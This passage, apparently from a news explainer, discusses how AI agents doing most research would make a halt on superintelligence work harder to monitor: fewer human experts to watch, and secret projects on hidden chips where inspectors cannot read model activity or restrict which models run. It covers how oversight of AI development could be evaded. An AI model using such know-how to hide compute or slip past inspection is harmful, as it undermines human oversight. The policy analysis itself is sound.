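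This makes restrictions on ordinary engineers less useful, but the few people who direct the work could become more important. The Decoder describes a future that Anthropic considers possible, in which people still choose the direction but a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. Liang Mong-song needed about 2,000 engineers to develop SMIC's chips. An AI researcher who joined a rival with capable agents and plenty of computing power might need far fewer colleagues. The rival would gain more from that one person, and a government might have fewer people to watch.

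That group would matter only while the agents still needed its judgement. In August 2025, Scher and his co-authors thought existing AI systems did not obviously seem able to contribute substantially to building superintelligence, which made a halt easier to monitor. Scher now warns that once AI can do most of the research, a secret project will need computing power but not human experts. Inspectors could still read what models were doing on the chips they monitored, or allow only approved models to run there. They could do neither on hidden chips, and hardly anyone might know enough to report the project.
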